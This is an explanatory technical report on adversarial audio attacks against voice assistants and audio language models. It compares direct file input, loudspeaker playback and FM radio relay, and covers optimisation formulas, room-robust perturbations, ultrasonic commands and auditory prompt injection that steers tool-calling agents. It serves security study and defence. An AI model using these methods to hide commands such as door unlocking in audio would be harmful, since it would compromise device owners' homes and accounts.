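# How Adversarial Audio Reaches Voice Assistants: Direct File Input, Loudspeaker Playback and Radio

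## How a voice assistant takes in sound, and three ways for an attacker to reach it

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, is software that takes spoken requests and acts on them. Voice assistants run on phones and smart speakers, and people use them to set timers, send messages, buy things and control lights and door locks. They process sound waves in a way that only roughly resembles human hearing. Adversarial audio exploits this difference. It is sound that someone has altered so that a machine transcribes or obeys something a human listener does not hear in it, such as a song that a phone transcribes as "open the door".

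Security researchers have been making adversarial audio since about 2015. How much it matters outside the laboratory depends heavily on how it reaches the assistant. An attacker can submit a file, play the sound from a loudspeaker in the room, or get it broadcast so that someone's radio plays it. These routes pass through different parts of the system, so a sound that works by one route may not work by another.

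### One command, from the kitchen to the door lock

When a person says "Hey Siri, unlock the front door" from across a kitchen, the microphone turns the pressure wave into a voltage, and a converter samples the voltage into a string of numbers. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) begins its account of speech recognition with this step. The microphone also picks up the dishwasher, the television and any music the smart speaker itself is playing, so the numbers represent those sounds as well as the request.

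Engineers call the software that cleans this up the front end. Apple's 2018 paper *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings* describes one in detail. At the HomePod's six microphones, the device's own music can be 30 to 40 decibels (dB) louder than a distant user, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the power. An echo canceller removes much of the music. It has a copy of what the device is playing, estimates how that will sound at the microphones, and subtracts the estimate. At high volume the remaining music is still 10 to 20 dB louder than the speech, so a neural network suppresses more of it. Other filters reduce late reverberation and, through a technique called beamforming, turn down sound from the direction of a noise source. When a person talks over a television, the system splits the mixture into separate streams. *Speech Processing for Digital Home Assistance*, by Haeb-Umbach,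 Watanabe and Nakatani, lists echo cancellation, microphone-array processing and dereverberation among the key algorithms of home assistants in general.

The HomePod then scores each stream for how well it matches "Hey Siri" and sends the best match to the speech recogniser, the model that turns speech into text. This selection rule matters for an attacker because it does not favour a living person over a television advertisement that contains the phrase.

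"Hey Siri" is a wake word, and its detector runs all the time. In an article written around the release of iOS 17, Apple describes detection in stages. A small network on a low-power processor discards audio that lacks the phrase, and a larger one re-scores what remains. On a personal device such as an iPhone, a speaker-identification model then compares the voice with phrases the owner spoke during set-up. Finally, several models examine the whole utterance, including the request, and can reverse the earlier decision. One of them uses the speech recogniser's candidate transcriptions, which tend to be few for a clear request and many for background noise.

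Apple designed these checks to prevent accidental triggers, such as an owner saying "seriously" or a stranger saying "cereal". A command hidden in a song might also produce many competing transcriptions and be rejected at the last stage, but this is a guess that tests on accidental triggers cannot confirm or rule out.

The speech recogniser then processes the recording, usually in the steps described in *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, called features, giving most weight to the frequencies that carry speech. A neural network then assigns each frame a probability for every character. A decoder searches for the most likely sequence and tidies it, so that a raw string such as "llo-ockk" becomes "lock".

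An attacker can target either the feature extraction or the network. Hard-coded signal processing usually computes the features, and it only approximates human hearing, so a sound that people take for noise can still produce the features of a spoken command. Small, well-chosen changes to the input can also greatly shift the network's probabilities.

A language-understanding component then uses the text to determine what the user wants and sends an instruction to a service or connected device, in this case the lock. If the recogniser has written "unlock the front door", this component receives only those words and has no way to detect that they came from a song.

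### Assistants built on audio language models

Some newer assistants use an audio language model, which takes sound as input and can answer or call tools without a separate transcription step. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this end-to-end design, in which a single model does everything, with the older "cascaded" design, in which separate modules convert speech to text, process the text and convert the reply back to speech. Some end-to-end models convert sound into discrete tokens and place them in the same sequence as text tokens. Others project acoustic features into the numerical space the language model uses for text, and hybrids do both. Some commercial voice agents built this way call tools directly from voice.

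A smart speaker running such a model would still need its microphones, and probably its echo canceller and wake word. The pipeline becomes shorter after capture, where the recogniser and the language-understanding component merge. Because the model can act without first producing a transcript, defenders lose a convenient place to inspect a request.

It also makes data and instructions harder to separate than they were in the cascaded assistant in the kitchen. When a user gives an audio language model a recording and asks for a summary, the recording is data and the request is an instruction, but both enter the same model and both may be sound. Chen and colleagues use "auditory prompt injection" for an attack in which a third party alters the recording so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Their method makes the model begin its response with the attacker's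 instruction, which it then treats as though it came from the user. The attacker cannot see or choose the user's question, so the altered recording has to work whatever the question is. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user and controls the whole input.

### What makes audio adversarial

The alteration has a simple formal description. Call the original song or speech the host audio, *x*, and the signal the attacker adds to it the perturbation, *δ*. The recogniser, *f*, transcribes *x* correctly, but it transcribes *x* + *δ* as the attacker's chosen text, *y*. Abdullah and colleagues give the standard way of looking for such a *δ*, which is to minimise

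ℓ( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) + *c* · ‖*δ*‖

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the text the attacker wants. The second measures the size of the perturbation, and the constant *c* sets how much that size counts relative to the first term. A program feeds the sound to the model, compares the output with *y*, adjusts *δ* slightly and tries again until the text matches. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular text, and untargeted if any wrong transcription will do. Untargeted attacks can disrupt a service but will rarely produce a specific command, such as one to unlock a door.

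Two related attacks need no such search. A rogue command is an ordinary spoken command from an unauthorised source, such as an actor in an advertisement who says the wake word and places an order. Everyone in the room can hear and understand it, and it works because the assistant accepts a stranger's voice. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of a real person, often to get past a check on who is speaking. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems*, regard the basic replay attack as a limited threat because a user can easily notice it.

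Papers use the term "replay attack" inconsistently. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, study systems that verify a speaker's identity, and they call any adversarial sound that a loudspeaker plays to a microphone "an over-the-air (OTA) attack or replay attack". Gong and Poellabauer go further and treat all the attacks in their survey as forms of replay, because an electronic device produces the signal instead of a live speaker. This broad definition is useful for designing a detector for loudspeakers, but it makes results harder to compare, because a defence that recognises recordings of the owner's voice may not detect an attack carried by a song.

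Ultrasonic commands are a borderline case for this report. They are also inaudible to people, but they depend on a quirk of microphone hardware and require a special transmitter near the device, so Gong and Poellabauer class them as hardware attacks.

### The three routes

In direct input, the attacker sends the audio file straight to the recogniser or to its API, the interface other software uses to access it. The file usually skips the microphone, the front end and the wake-word detector, so the model receives almost exactly the numbers the attacker computed. But Gong and Poellabauer cite work suggesting that malware with high permissions on a phone could feed an audio file into the microphone input without playing it aloud. Such a file would presumably still need the wake word.

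An attacker who sends a doctored file to a transcription service does little harm, because the wrong transcript comes back to the attacker. The file becomes dangerous when someone else's assistant processes it. Chen and colleagues list ways this could happen: a user uploads a music clip or a recorded conversation, a participant in an online meeting plays the altered sound through their own audio, or a self-hosted agent fetches media from web pages and messages without anyone monitoring it. In all of these cases, the attacker can be far from the victim.

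In over-the-air playback, a loudspeaker plays the audio and the target's microphone captures it, together with the room's echoes and noise. On a finished product, the sound must then pass through the front end, the wake-word detector and any speaker check before it reaches the recogniser. Published experiments often skip some of these stages. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up in which one device plays the sound, a receiver a few metres away records it, and the recording goes to a speech recogniser. This tests transmission through the air and the microphone, but can leave out the product's echo canceller and wake-word detector.

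In a radio relay attack, a station transmits the audio, and a receiver near the target plays it aloud into the target's microphone. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used songs as host audio partly because people already play music from radio stations and YouTube, so one altered song could reach many assistants. Transmission can distort the audio, and the room then distorts it further. The choice of receiver probably matters too. If the smart speaker itself plays the station, its echo canceller has a copy of the signal and subtracts it from the microphone input. If a separate radio plays the station, the canceller has no copy to subtract.

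Papers use several names for the same routes. Yuan and colleagues introduced WAV-To-API (WTA) for direct input and WAV-Air-API (WAA) for over-the-air playback, with "WAV" referring to the common audio file format. Abdullah and colleagues write "over-line" and "over-air", and Wang and colleagues write "over-the-line" and "over-the-air". The 2020 systematisation has two further classes. "Over-telephony-network" covers audio sent through a phone call to a system that transcribes it, with static, compression and lost packets affecting the sound. "Over-others" covers the remaining routes, such as MP3 compression. Abdullah and colleagues rank an attack that survives only MP3 compression above one that needs an unaltered file, and below one that survives a phone line or the air.

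That scheme has no separate class for radio relay. The first half of the relay resembles the phone call and the second resembles over-air playback, so success in only one half is weak evidence that an attack would work through both.

| Route | Access and proximity | Equipment | Knowledge of the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input | A way to get a file or stream into the assistant; any distance | A computer | The parameters of the target or a close relative, or enough queries to the target | The service that accepts the audio; the developer who decides which tools the model may call |
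| Over-the-air playback | A loudspeaker within range of the microphone, either the attacker's or one playing the victim's own media | A loudspeaker, plus an attack that tolerates unfamiliar rooms and hardware | As for direct input, plus some idea of what rooms and loudspeakers do to sound | The device maker; the owner; anyone present who notices something odd |
| Radio relay | Airtime, and a receiver already playing near the target | A broadcast channel | As for playback, with little chance to adjust to any one room | The broadcaster and the radio regulator; after them the device maker and the owner |

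The last column is a judgement about who has control at each point. No bystander is likely to hear direct input, so the service provider has most of the responsibility. A broadcast passes through an organisation that could lose its licence, which gives that organisation a reason to prevent attacks.

### What the attacker knows, and how faint the change is

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the target model's parameters, as with open-source recognisers such as Kaldi, and can use them to compute which change to the sound moves the output towards the chosen text. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, as with Siri or Alexa, and has to learn by sending queries. Each query may cost money, and too many may alert the provider. Abdullah and colleagues add two more categories: grey-box, where the attacker has partial knowledge, and no-box, where the attacker cannot query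 the target at all, such as a system that transcribes intercepted phone calls.

When a recogniser is a black box, an attacker can make the attack on an open model instead. This succeeds only if the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the black-box recogniser. Researchers have disagreed about whether audio attacks transfer. Gong and Poellabauer argued in 2018 that recognisers use such similar features and architectures that adversarial examples are close to universal. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues reported that adversarial songs made on Kaldi also worked on iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser. Two years later, Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks relying on gradient-based optimisation almost always failed to transfer, even between two copies of a recogniser trained separately with the same architecture, data, settings and random seeds. They exempted attacks on the feature-extraction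 step, which depend less on the particular model.

More recent evidence complicates the 2020 result but does not quite reverse it. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used adversarial audio made on their own machines to steer commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure into unauthorised actions. They note that many providers publish their audio language models or release closely related variants. An attacker who can study one of these models is hardly working against a black box, however little access the product itself allows. Transferring the attack to an unrelated, unpublished model is a harder test.

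The faintness of the change has its own measure, the perturbation signal-to-noise ratio, or perturbation SNR. It compares the power of the host audio with the power of the perturbation, on the logarithmic decibel scale:

perturbation SNR = 10 · log₁₀( *P*(host audio) / *P*(perturbation) )

At 0 dB, the host audio and the perturbation have equal power. At 20 dB, the host audio has 100 times the power of the perturbation. A higher figure means a fainter perturbation relative to the host audio. Engineers also use "signal-to-noise ratio" to compare speech with a room's background noise, which is a different quantity.

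Early figures suggest that an attack needs a louder perturbation to work over the air. Zhan and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios of 15 to 45 dB for a 2018 attack by Carlini and Wagner, who did not claim it would work over the air. For *CommanderSong*, which was designed for loudspeaker playback, they report 1.3 to 1.7 dB, meaning the perturbation had roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the song's power. The attacks also differed in target and method, so the comparison is only indicative.

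Success rates also need careful reading. Zhan and colleagues note that over-the-air results vary each time a file is played. One file may succeed in one of a hundred attempts and another in ten, and a paper could list both as successful. It also matters whether the rate counts correct words or complete commands, because an assistant that receives most of a command may still do nothing.

Perturbation SNR also doesn't directly measure what a person will notice. Chen and colleagues shape their perturbation to resemble natural reverberation, so that a listener thinks the altered recording was made in an echoing room. Such a change can be fairly powerful and still go unnoticed, while a much weaker hiss in a quiet passage of speech might reveal the attack.

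## What each route does to the sound wave

An attacker who computes a perturbation knows every sample value in the altered file, but the recogniser may receive different values, and how much they differ depends on the route. Each route applies an operation to *x* + *δ*, the host audio plus the perturbation. Writing out these operations shows where the perturbation is likely to be lost.

Direct input is the simplest. If *r* is the signal that reaches the recogniser, then

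*r* = *C*( *x* + *δ* )

where *C* stands for whatever the service does to an uploaded file. A change from one lossless format to another leaves the numbers alone. A lower sampling rate discards the highest frequencies. MP3 compression discards more, and Abdullah and colleagues expect some of the perturbation to go with it. They also describe a preprocessing step in which a voice-activity detector picks out the stretches that contain speech, so even an uploaded file may lose its first fraction of a second.

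Over-the-air playback adds a filter and some noise:

*r* = *h* ∗ ( *x* + *δ* ) + *n*

The noise, *n*, includes everything from traffic to the microphone's own hiss. The filter, *h*, combines the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. Its main ingredient is the room impulse response, which is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted a single click: first the click, then a string of weaker echoes. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, build their attack on this model. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces every sample of the sound with a scaled copy of the click-and-echo pattern and adds up the copies. For a sound *s* and a response *M* samples long,

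( *h* ∗ *s* )(*k*) = *h*(0) · *s*(*k*) + *h*(1) · *s*(*k* − 1) + … + *h*(*M* − 1) · *s*(*k* − *M* + 1)

Each recorded sample is therefore a weighted sum of the last *M* samples played. Schönherr and colleagues used responses from 512 to 8,192 samples long, which at 16,000 samples a second cover from 32 milliseconds to about half a second of echoes.

Convolution acts on the two parts of the sound separately, so *h* ∗ (*x* + *δ*) equals *h* ∗ *x* plus *h* ∗ *δ*. The perturbation is still in the sound, but the room has changed it from *δ* to *h* ∗ *δ*, which the attacker never tested.

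Background noise degrades the perturbation more than the song. If a song plays 20 dB above the noise in a living room and the perturbation is 30 dB below the song (a perturbation SNR of 30 dB), the perturbation arrives 10 dB below the noise, with a tenth of the noise's power. People in the room can still follow the song easily.

Radio relay puts a broadcast link in front of all this:

*r* = *h* ∗ ( *B*( *x* + *δ* ) + *n*₁ ) + *n*₂

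*B* represents the station's processing and the link, *n*₁ is the hiss that the transmission and the receiver add, and *n*₂ is the noise in the room. The receiver's loudspeaker plays the hiss along with the song, so the room filters both. Many stations also turn quiet passages up and loud ones down before they transmit. This adjustment changes with the host audio, so no fixed filter can represent it. An attacker would have to model it separately or hope that it has little effect on the attack.

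### One echo, worked through

A single reflection is enough to show what *h* does. Suppose the microphone picks up the sound directly, then picks it up again from a wall. The second path is about 1.7 m longer, so the echo arrives 5 milliseconds late, and it has 0.6 of the original amplitude:

*r*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + 0.6 · *s*(*t* − 0.005)

A 200 Hz tone repeats every 5 milliseconds. Its echo lines up with the direct sound, and the two add to 1.6 times the original amplitude. The same happens at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and every other multiple of 200. A 100 Hz tone is half a cycle out of step with its echo, so the echo subtracts and leaves 0.4. That also happens at 300 Hz, 500 Hz and so on. For any frequency *f* in hertz, the gain is

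|*H*(*f*)| = √( 1.36 + 1.2 · cos(2π · 0.005 · *f*) )

The gain varies from about +4 dB to −8 dB. Two frequencies only 100 Hz apart can differ in level by 12 dB, a sixteenfold difference in power.

The pattern also changes when anything in the room moves. At 2,000 Hz, a wavelength is about 17 cm. If someone slides the phone so that the extra path shrinks by half a wavelength, about 8.5 cm, the gain at that frequency drops from the top of the range to the bottom. A real room has thousands of reflections, each with its own delay and strength.

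Speech stays recognisable because its information is spread widely. Vowels differ in the positions of their broad energy peaks, which are often many hundreds of hertz apart, and a pattern of narrow peaks and dips does not move them. The recogniser's feature extraction also pools energy over bands that widen with frequency, so at higher frequencies a single band covers both a peak and a dip. Engineers can also train recognisers on speech with added echoes, so that the recognisers map many different waveforms to the same words.

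The pooling ought to help the perturbation too, up to a point. But the basic attack penalises the size of *δ*, so the search keeps shrinking the change until it only just produces the attacker's text. This removes any margin that might have absorbed a 12 dB swing. Also, nobody has trained the recogniser to treat an echoing version of *δ* as equivalent to *δ*.

A short delay can disrupt an adversarial file even without echoes. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added less than 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of four adversarial files made with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method for direct input. They then fed the files straight to DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser that the files targeted. DeepSpeech produced the attacker's text exactly from the original files, but after the silence was added, its transcripts were up to 30 single-character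 edits away from that text.

The cause is how the recogniser cuts up the recording. DeepSpeech divides each second into 50 steps, which at 16,000 samples a second makes 320 samples per step. A delay of 320 samples puts the cuts back in the same places relative to the sound. Almost any other delay moves them, and the features change. A sample lasts only 62.5 microseconds, and Dörr and colleagues calculate that the sound arrives one sample later for every 2.1 cm between loudspeaker and microphone. In a room, an attacker has no practical way to control the delay, because they would need to know that distance to within a couple of centimetres and the instant the device began to listen.

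Dörr and colleagues ran the same test on files published by Qin and colleagues, who had used simulated room echoes to make their attack more robust. The files designed mainly for robustness tolerated the added silence fairly well. A second set, designed with more emphasis on being hard to hear, tolerated it less. Designing files to withstand echoes seems to give some protection against delays too, probably because an echo is a delayed copy of the sound.

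### Which frequencies get through

A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a recogniser that samples at 16 kHz uses nothing above 8 kHz. FM broadcasting passes audio up to about 15 kHz, while a narrowband phone line passes roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz.

With direct input, the attacker can use the whole range up to 8 kHz, including frequencies that a small loudspeaker would barely reproduce. An optimiser that isn't constrained to avoid those frequencies will probably use them, which is another reason a file-based attack can fail when played through a loudspeaker.

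FM's upper frequency limit should not affect the perturbation, because the recogniser doesn't use the frequencies that FM cuts off. The broadcast link should add only a little hiss and the effects of the station's processing, so an attack that already works through a loudspeaker in a room should be only slightly harder to deliver by radio, provided that reception is good. In Yakura and Sakuma's 2018 experiment, the same files worked from a loudspeaker and over a short FM link, which fits this prediction.

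A narrowband phone line should be much worse, because it passes only 3,100 Hz of the recogniser's 8,000 Hz range, or about 39 per cent. A perturbation spread over the full range would lose most of its frequencies, although an attacker who knew about the phone line could compute one that stayed within the range it passes. Newer wideband calls carry frequencies up to about 7 kHz and should do less damage.

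Lossy compression changes sound in ways that bandwidth doesn't measure, which matters for internet radio and uploaded MP3s. A loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders save space by storing masked sounds coarsely or not at all. Attackers use masking to decide where a perturbation can go without anyone hearing it. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) takes its model of human hearing from the MPEG audio standard, part of the family that defines MP3. The better masking conceals a perturbation, the more of it lies in the parts of the sound that an encoder stores coarsely or discards. How much survives presumably depends on the bit rate, since encoders discard less at higher bit rates.

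### Computing one perturbation for many rooms

Schönherr and colleagues call it practically impossible to predict *h* exactly without access to the room. An attacker targeting a stranger's kitchen can instead look for a perturbation that works across a large collection of rooms, hoping that the kitchen resembles some of them.

The technique, called expectation over transformation, came from image recognition. Athalye and colleagues used it in 2018 to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. They optimised over many views of the object at once. For audio, attackers optimise over many rooms instead.

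Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, adapt the basic objective for direct input in three steps. The first restricts the perturbation to frequencies that survive playback and recording, since loudspeakers and microphones cut sounds outside the audible range. They replace *δ* with *P*(*δ*), where *P* is a filter that passes only 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, a band they chose because they observed less distortion there. This band is well within the range of FM, but a narrowband phone line would cut off its top fifth.

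Next they add the room's echoes, so the recogniser inside the attacker's program receives *h* ∗ (*x* + *P*(*δ*)) instead of the clean sum. Since *h* is unknown, they average the loss over a set of responses, *H*. Their set contained 615 responses recorded in real spaces, taken from databases that other researchers had built for work on removing reverberation.

Finally they add random noise, *w*, so that the attack can't depend on details that a little hiss would wipe out. The complete objective is

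minimise over *δ*:  E[ ℓ( *f*( *h* ∗ (*x* + *P*(*δ*)) + *w* ), *y* ) ] + *c* · ‖*δ*‖

where E means the average over rooms *h* drawn from *H* and over random noise *w*. No program can compute that average exactly, so at each step it draws a handful of rooms at random, measures the loss in those, and adjusts *δ* to bring it down.

This is the playback equation placed inside the original attack. It has no term for a broadcast link, though Yakura and Sakuma suggest that the random noise also covers the noise of FM transmission. They acknowledge that noise should also enter before the echoes, because the playback equipment adds some, but they left it out to make the optimisation easier. The radio relay equation has noise in both places. Omitting the earlier noise is reasonable for a strong, clear signal but less so for a weak station, where the receiver plays hiss into the room that might drown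 out the perturbation.

They also removed the ingredients in turn, using one short phrase and two pieces of music. Of the partial combinations they tried, only the filter with the noise produced an attack that worked through a loudspeaker. But without the room responses, the perturbation had to be louder than the music, at about −4 dB perturbation SNR. With all three ingredients, the SNR was 9.3 dB for one piece and 11.8 dB for the other, so the perturbation needed between 20 and 40 times less power relative to the music. Two clips are thin evidence, but a natural interpretation is that noise forces the attack to keep some margin, and the room responses help the optimiser put that margin where it is useful.

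Later versions keep the same structure but change its components. Schönherr and colleagues simulate a new room after every few steps. Ettenhofer and colleagues use a neural network to generate new room responses at every step, and they shift the start of the audio by a random amount to deal with the timing problem. They also replace ‖*δ*‖ with a penalty on the audible parts of the perturbation.

An average over rooms can be low even if the attack fails completely in a few of them. An attacker who broadcasts to thousands of homes can accept those failures, but one with a single target needs the attack to work in that target's room, which a low average doesn't guarantee.

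### What a simulated room leaves out

Schönherr and colleagues simulate empty, box-shaped rooms. Ten numbers describe each room: three for its dimensions, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and one for the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. They concede that this may seem "overly simple" and list furniture, people and the reflective properties of the walls among the things that affect sound in a real room. Their perturbations still got some complete commands through in real rooms, so the box model is evidently accurate enough to be useful.

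Equipment is a larger omission. In *Metamorph* (2020), Chen, Shangguan and colleagues traced most playback distortion to the devices and the path between them, which pass some frequencies better than others, and found that the two affect sound differently. A simulated box-shaped room models only the path. Recorded responses also include the effects of real equipment, but only the equipment used to make the recordings.

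The equation itself has other gaps. It holds *h* fixed, but *h* changes when people walk about or open doors. It treats the loudspeaker as a linear filter, but a cheap loudspeaker at high volume creates new frequencies. Random hiss doesn't represent the sound of a television or a conversation well. The equation also leaves out a finished product's front end, parts of which adapt to the incoming sound.

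### Ultrasound and the microphone

Ultrasonic attacks depend on an effect that the playback equation ignores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model a microphone as a device whose output contains a small amount of the input squared:

*s*out = *A* · *s*in + *B* · *s*in²

The attacker takes an ordinary spoken command, *m*(*t*), and uses it to vary the strength of a tone too high for people to hear:

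*s*in = ( 1 + *m*(*t*) ) · cos(2π*f*c*t*)

Squaring this produces one part at twice the tone's frequency and another part with no high tone in it at all. The microphone's circuitry then filters out everything ultrasonic, which leaves

( *B* / 2 ) · ( 1 + 2*m*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)² )

The constant carries no sound. The middle term is the command, now at normal speech frequencies, and the last is distortion, which stays small if *m* is small. The filter meant to block ultrasound comes after the squaring, so it does not remove the command.

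The model receives a slightly distorted spoken command and transcribes it correctly. The attack doesn't depend on the recogniser's parameters, so training the model to resist perturbations would not address the cause. The results varied with the hardware. Zhang and colleagues could send commands to Siri from 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s but only 7.5 cm on an iPhone 5s, while two iPhone SEs behaved alike. The researchers recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound.

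*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports a longer range than earlier work, 8.85 m, and an average success rate of 76 per cent across five assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasound through a tabletop to phones lying on it and activated the assistants on six phone models, with median success rates above 89.8 per cent. Different frequencies travel through the table at different speeds, which smears the command, so the attack has to compensate.

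The other routes don't have the bandwidth to carry ultrasound. A 16 kHz file can't contain it, and FM doesn't transmit it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide ultrasonic commands in an online video, but they also found that the best tones for many devices were above 24 kHz, the upper limit for a soundtrack at the common rate of 48,000 samples a second.

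## Experiments that sent the same attack by file, loudspeaker and FM radio

Success rates from different papers are a poor guide to how much harder each route makes an attack, because the papers also differ in recogniser, command, equipment and scoring. Two projects from 2018 avoid some of these differences by testing the same attack over more than one route. Yuan and colleagues sent their *CommanderSong* attack as files, then through loudspeakers, then over FM. Yakura and Sakuma, in a paper finalised in 2019, played the same clips through a loudspeaker and over FM and counted the successes for each. Their recognisers are long out of date, so the percentages don't predict how a current assistant would respond. The differences between routes should hold up better, since rooms and radios haven't changed much.

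### CommanderSong as a file and through a loudspeaker

Yuan and colleagues used Kaldi with ASpIRE, a published model for it, so they could see every parameter. Kaldi's neural network estimates which fragment of a speech sound each short frame of audio contains. The researchers ran a clean recording of the command through Kaldi and noted the sequence of fragments. They then adjusted a song in small steps, within a fixed limit on the size of the changes, until the network found nearly the same sequence in the song. They also sped up the command so that it would alter less of the song. They estimated that people need six or more frames to recognise a speech sound, while most recognisers need only three or four.

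The attack depends on the song as well as the perturbation added to it. When the researchers used silence in place of a song, the method produced audio that sounded very similar to the spoken command. When they subtracted a song from its altered version and played the perturbation alone, the attack failed. They assume that parts of the original song combine with the perturbation to form the sounds of the command.

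For direct input, they hid 12 commands in 26 downloaded songs to make more than 200 altered files, and Kaldi transcribed every command without a wrong word. The perturbation SNR averaged between 14 and 18.6 dB, depending on the command. The perturbation has about 4 per cent of the song's power at 14 dB and about 1.4 per cent at 18.6 dB.

Such files typically fail when a loudspeaker plays them, so Yuan and colleagues made a second set of clips designed to survive playback. At first they recorded the noise that their own equipment added and included it in the search, but clips made that way might have worked only with that equipment, so they replaced the recorded noise with random noise. They tested the clips in a meeting room 16 metres long and 8 metres wide, with the loudspeaker 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S. They knew of no commercial device that ran Kaldi, so they used the iPhone only to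 record the sound and then passed the recording to Kaldi.

| Loudspeaker | "Echo ask Capital One to make a credit card payment" (1.7 dB) | "Okay Google call one one zero one one nine one two zero" (1.3 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| JBL Clip 2 portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

At these levels the perturbation has about 68 and 74 per cent of the song's power. The same two commands had averaged 15.8 and 14.8 dB as files, so playing them across 1.5 metres of air took roughly 26 and 22 times as much perturbation power relative to the song. Computing time barely changed, at about two hours per clip in either case, so the drawback was almost entirely in how the song sounded.

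For the same clip, results differed by as much as 36 points between loudspeakers. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the JBL did best because it had the best sound quality. An attacker who relies on the victim's equipment could not choose the loudspeaker.

These percentages count correct words rather than complete commands, so they can overstate the attack's success. For the ten-word Capital One command, 90 per cent could mean that nine plays in ten produced the whole command, or that every play lost one word. For the 12-word phone command, a score of 96 per cent means that between 52 and 96 per cent of the transcripts were complete, while a score of 60 per cent means that anywhere from zero to 60 per cent were. The difference matters for a phone number because one wrong digit calls somebody else. Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of plays behind each figure. Later summaries omit that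 the percentages count words. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) lists CommanderSong's over-the-air success rate as about 80 per cent, close to the average of the six word-level figures above.

### iFLYTEK, YouTube and the first FM test

The Kaldi tests changed the clips as well as the route, since the files carried a faint perturbation and the loudspeakers played a strong one. Yuan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the route in tests on two products from iFLYTEK, whose recogniser was a black box to them. They uploaded clips made for playback to iFLYREC, which transcribes audio files, and played them from loudspeakers to iFLYTEK Input, a voice keyboard for phones, on four phone models.

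"Open the door" and "good night" scored 100 per cent on both products. "Airplane mode on" scored 66 per cent as a file and zero through the air. The phrase has three words, so 66 per cent probably means that iFLYREC got two of them right, which would not switch on airplane mode. The drop to zero could be due to the room or to a difference in models, since an online transcription service and a phone keyboard may well have run different ones.

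Two demonstrations followed, both using the command "open the door". For the YouTube demonstration, the researchers repeated a five-second clip four times in a 20-second video and played it through a desktop computer's loudspeaker. The keyboard transcribed the command with the phone up to half a metre away, but the researchers don't say how many of the four repetitions it transcribed.

For FM, they transmitted the clip and tuned a radio to it. Near the radio, they ran the iFLYTEK Input keyboard inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, on three phones. They report that the keyboard "can always successfully recognize" the command but give no number of plays, distance or volume. The keyboard only displayed the words as text, so no wake-word detector had to respond first and nothing acted on the command afterwards. The same command had already scored 100 per cent through a loudspeaker, so the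 test could have revealed only a severe effect of the radio link. It is good evidence that an adversarial song can still fool a commercial recogniser after FM transmission, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) soon found another weakness in the attack. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, they report that CommanderSong clips stopped working when they changed a single Kaldi setting, though they add that Yuan and colleagues had never claimed the clips would survive such a change. They also failed to reproduce one of the original results. Yuan and colleagues had altered ten of their clips again with Carlini and Wagner's method for DeepSpeech, and reported that both Kaldi and DeepSpeech then transcribed the command. When Zeng and colleagues followed the same two steps, the clips fooled DeepSpeech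 but no longer fooled Kaldi.

The strength of the perturbation may explain why clips that fail on a slightly altered Kaldi can succeed on iFLYTEK. As Yuan and colleagues raised the noise in their search, the clips came to resemble the spoken command more and the song less. A clip at 1.5 dB may contain enough of a real command for an unrelated recogniser to pick it up. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers some support, because clips made for one version of DeepSpeech with an added method for robustness transferred to other versions and to a Microsoft service. If this explanation is right, making a clip robust enough to play over the air also makes it more likely to work on other recognisers.

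### The same clips by loudspeaker and by FM

Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech, whose recurrent network carries information from one frame to the next. They point out that CommanderSong's frame-by-frame method can't handle such a network. Yuan and colleagues had tried several of their CommanderSong clips on DeepSpeech without success.

Yakura and Sakuma computed their clips by averaging over recorded rooms and random noise, as the previous section described. They hid three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in both the opening of Bach's first cello suite and a song by Owl City. During the search, they played each of 500 intermediate versions ten times. A play counted as a success only if DeepSpeech transcribed the phrase exactly, which is much stricter than counting correct words.

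For each of the six combinations, they found a version that worked in all ten trials through the loudspeaker and all ten over FM. With "hello world", those versions had a perturbation SNR of 9.3 dB in the Bach and 11.8 dB in the Owl City song. They then looked for the faintest perturbation for each combination that still worked at least half the time by both routes.

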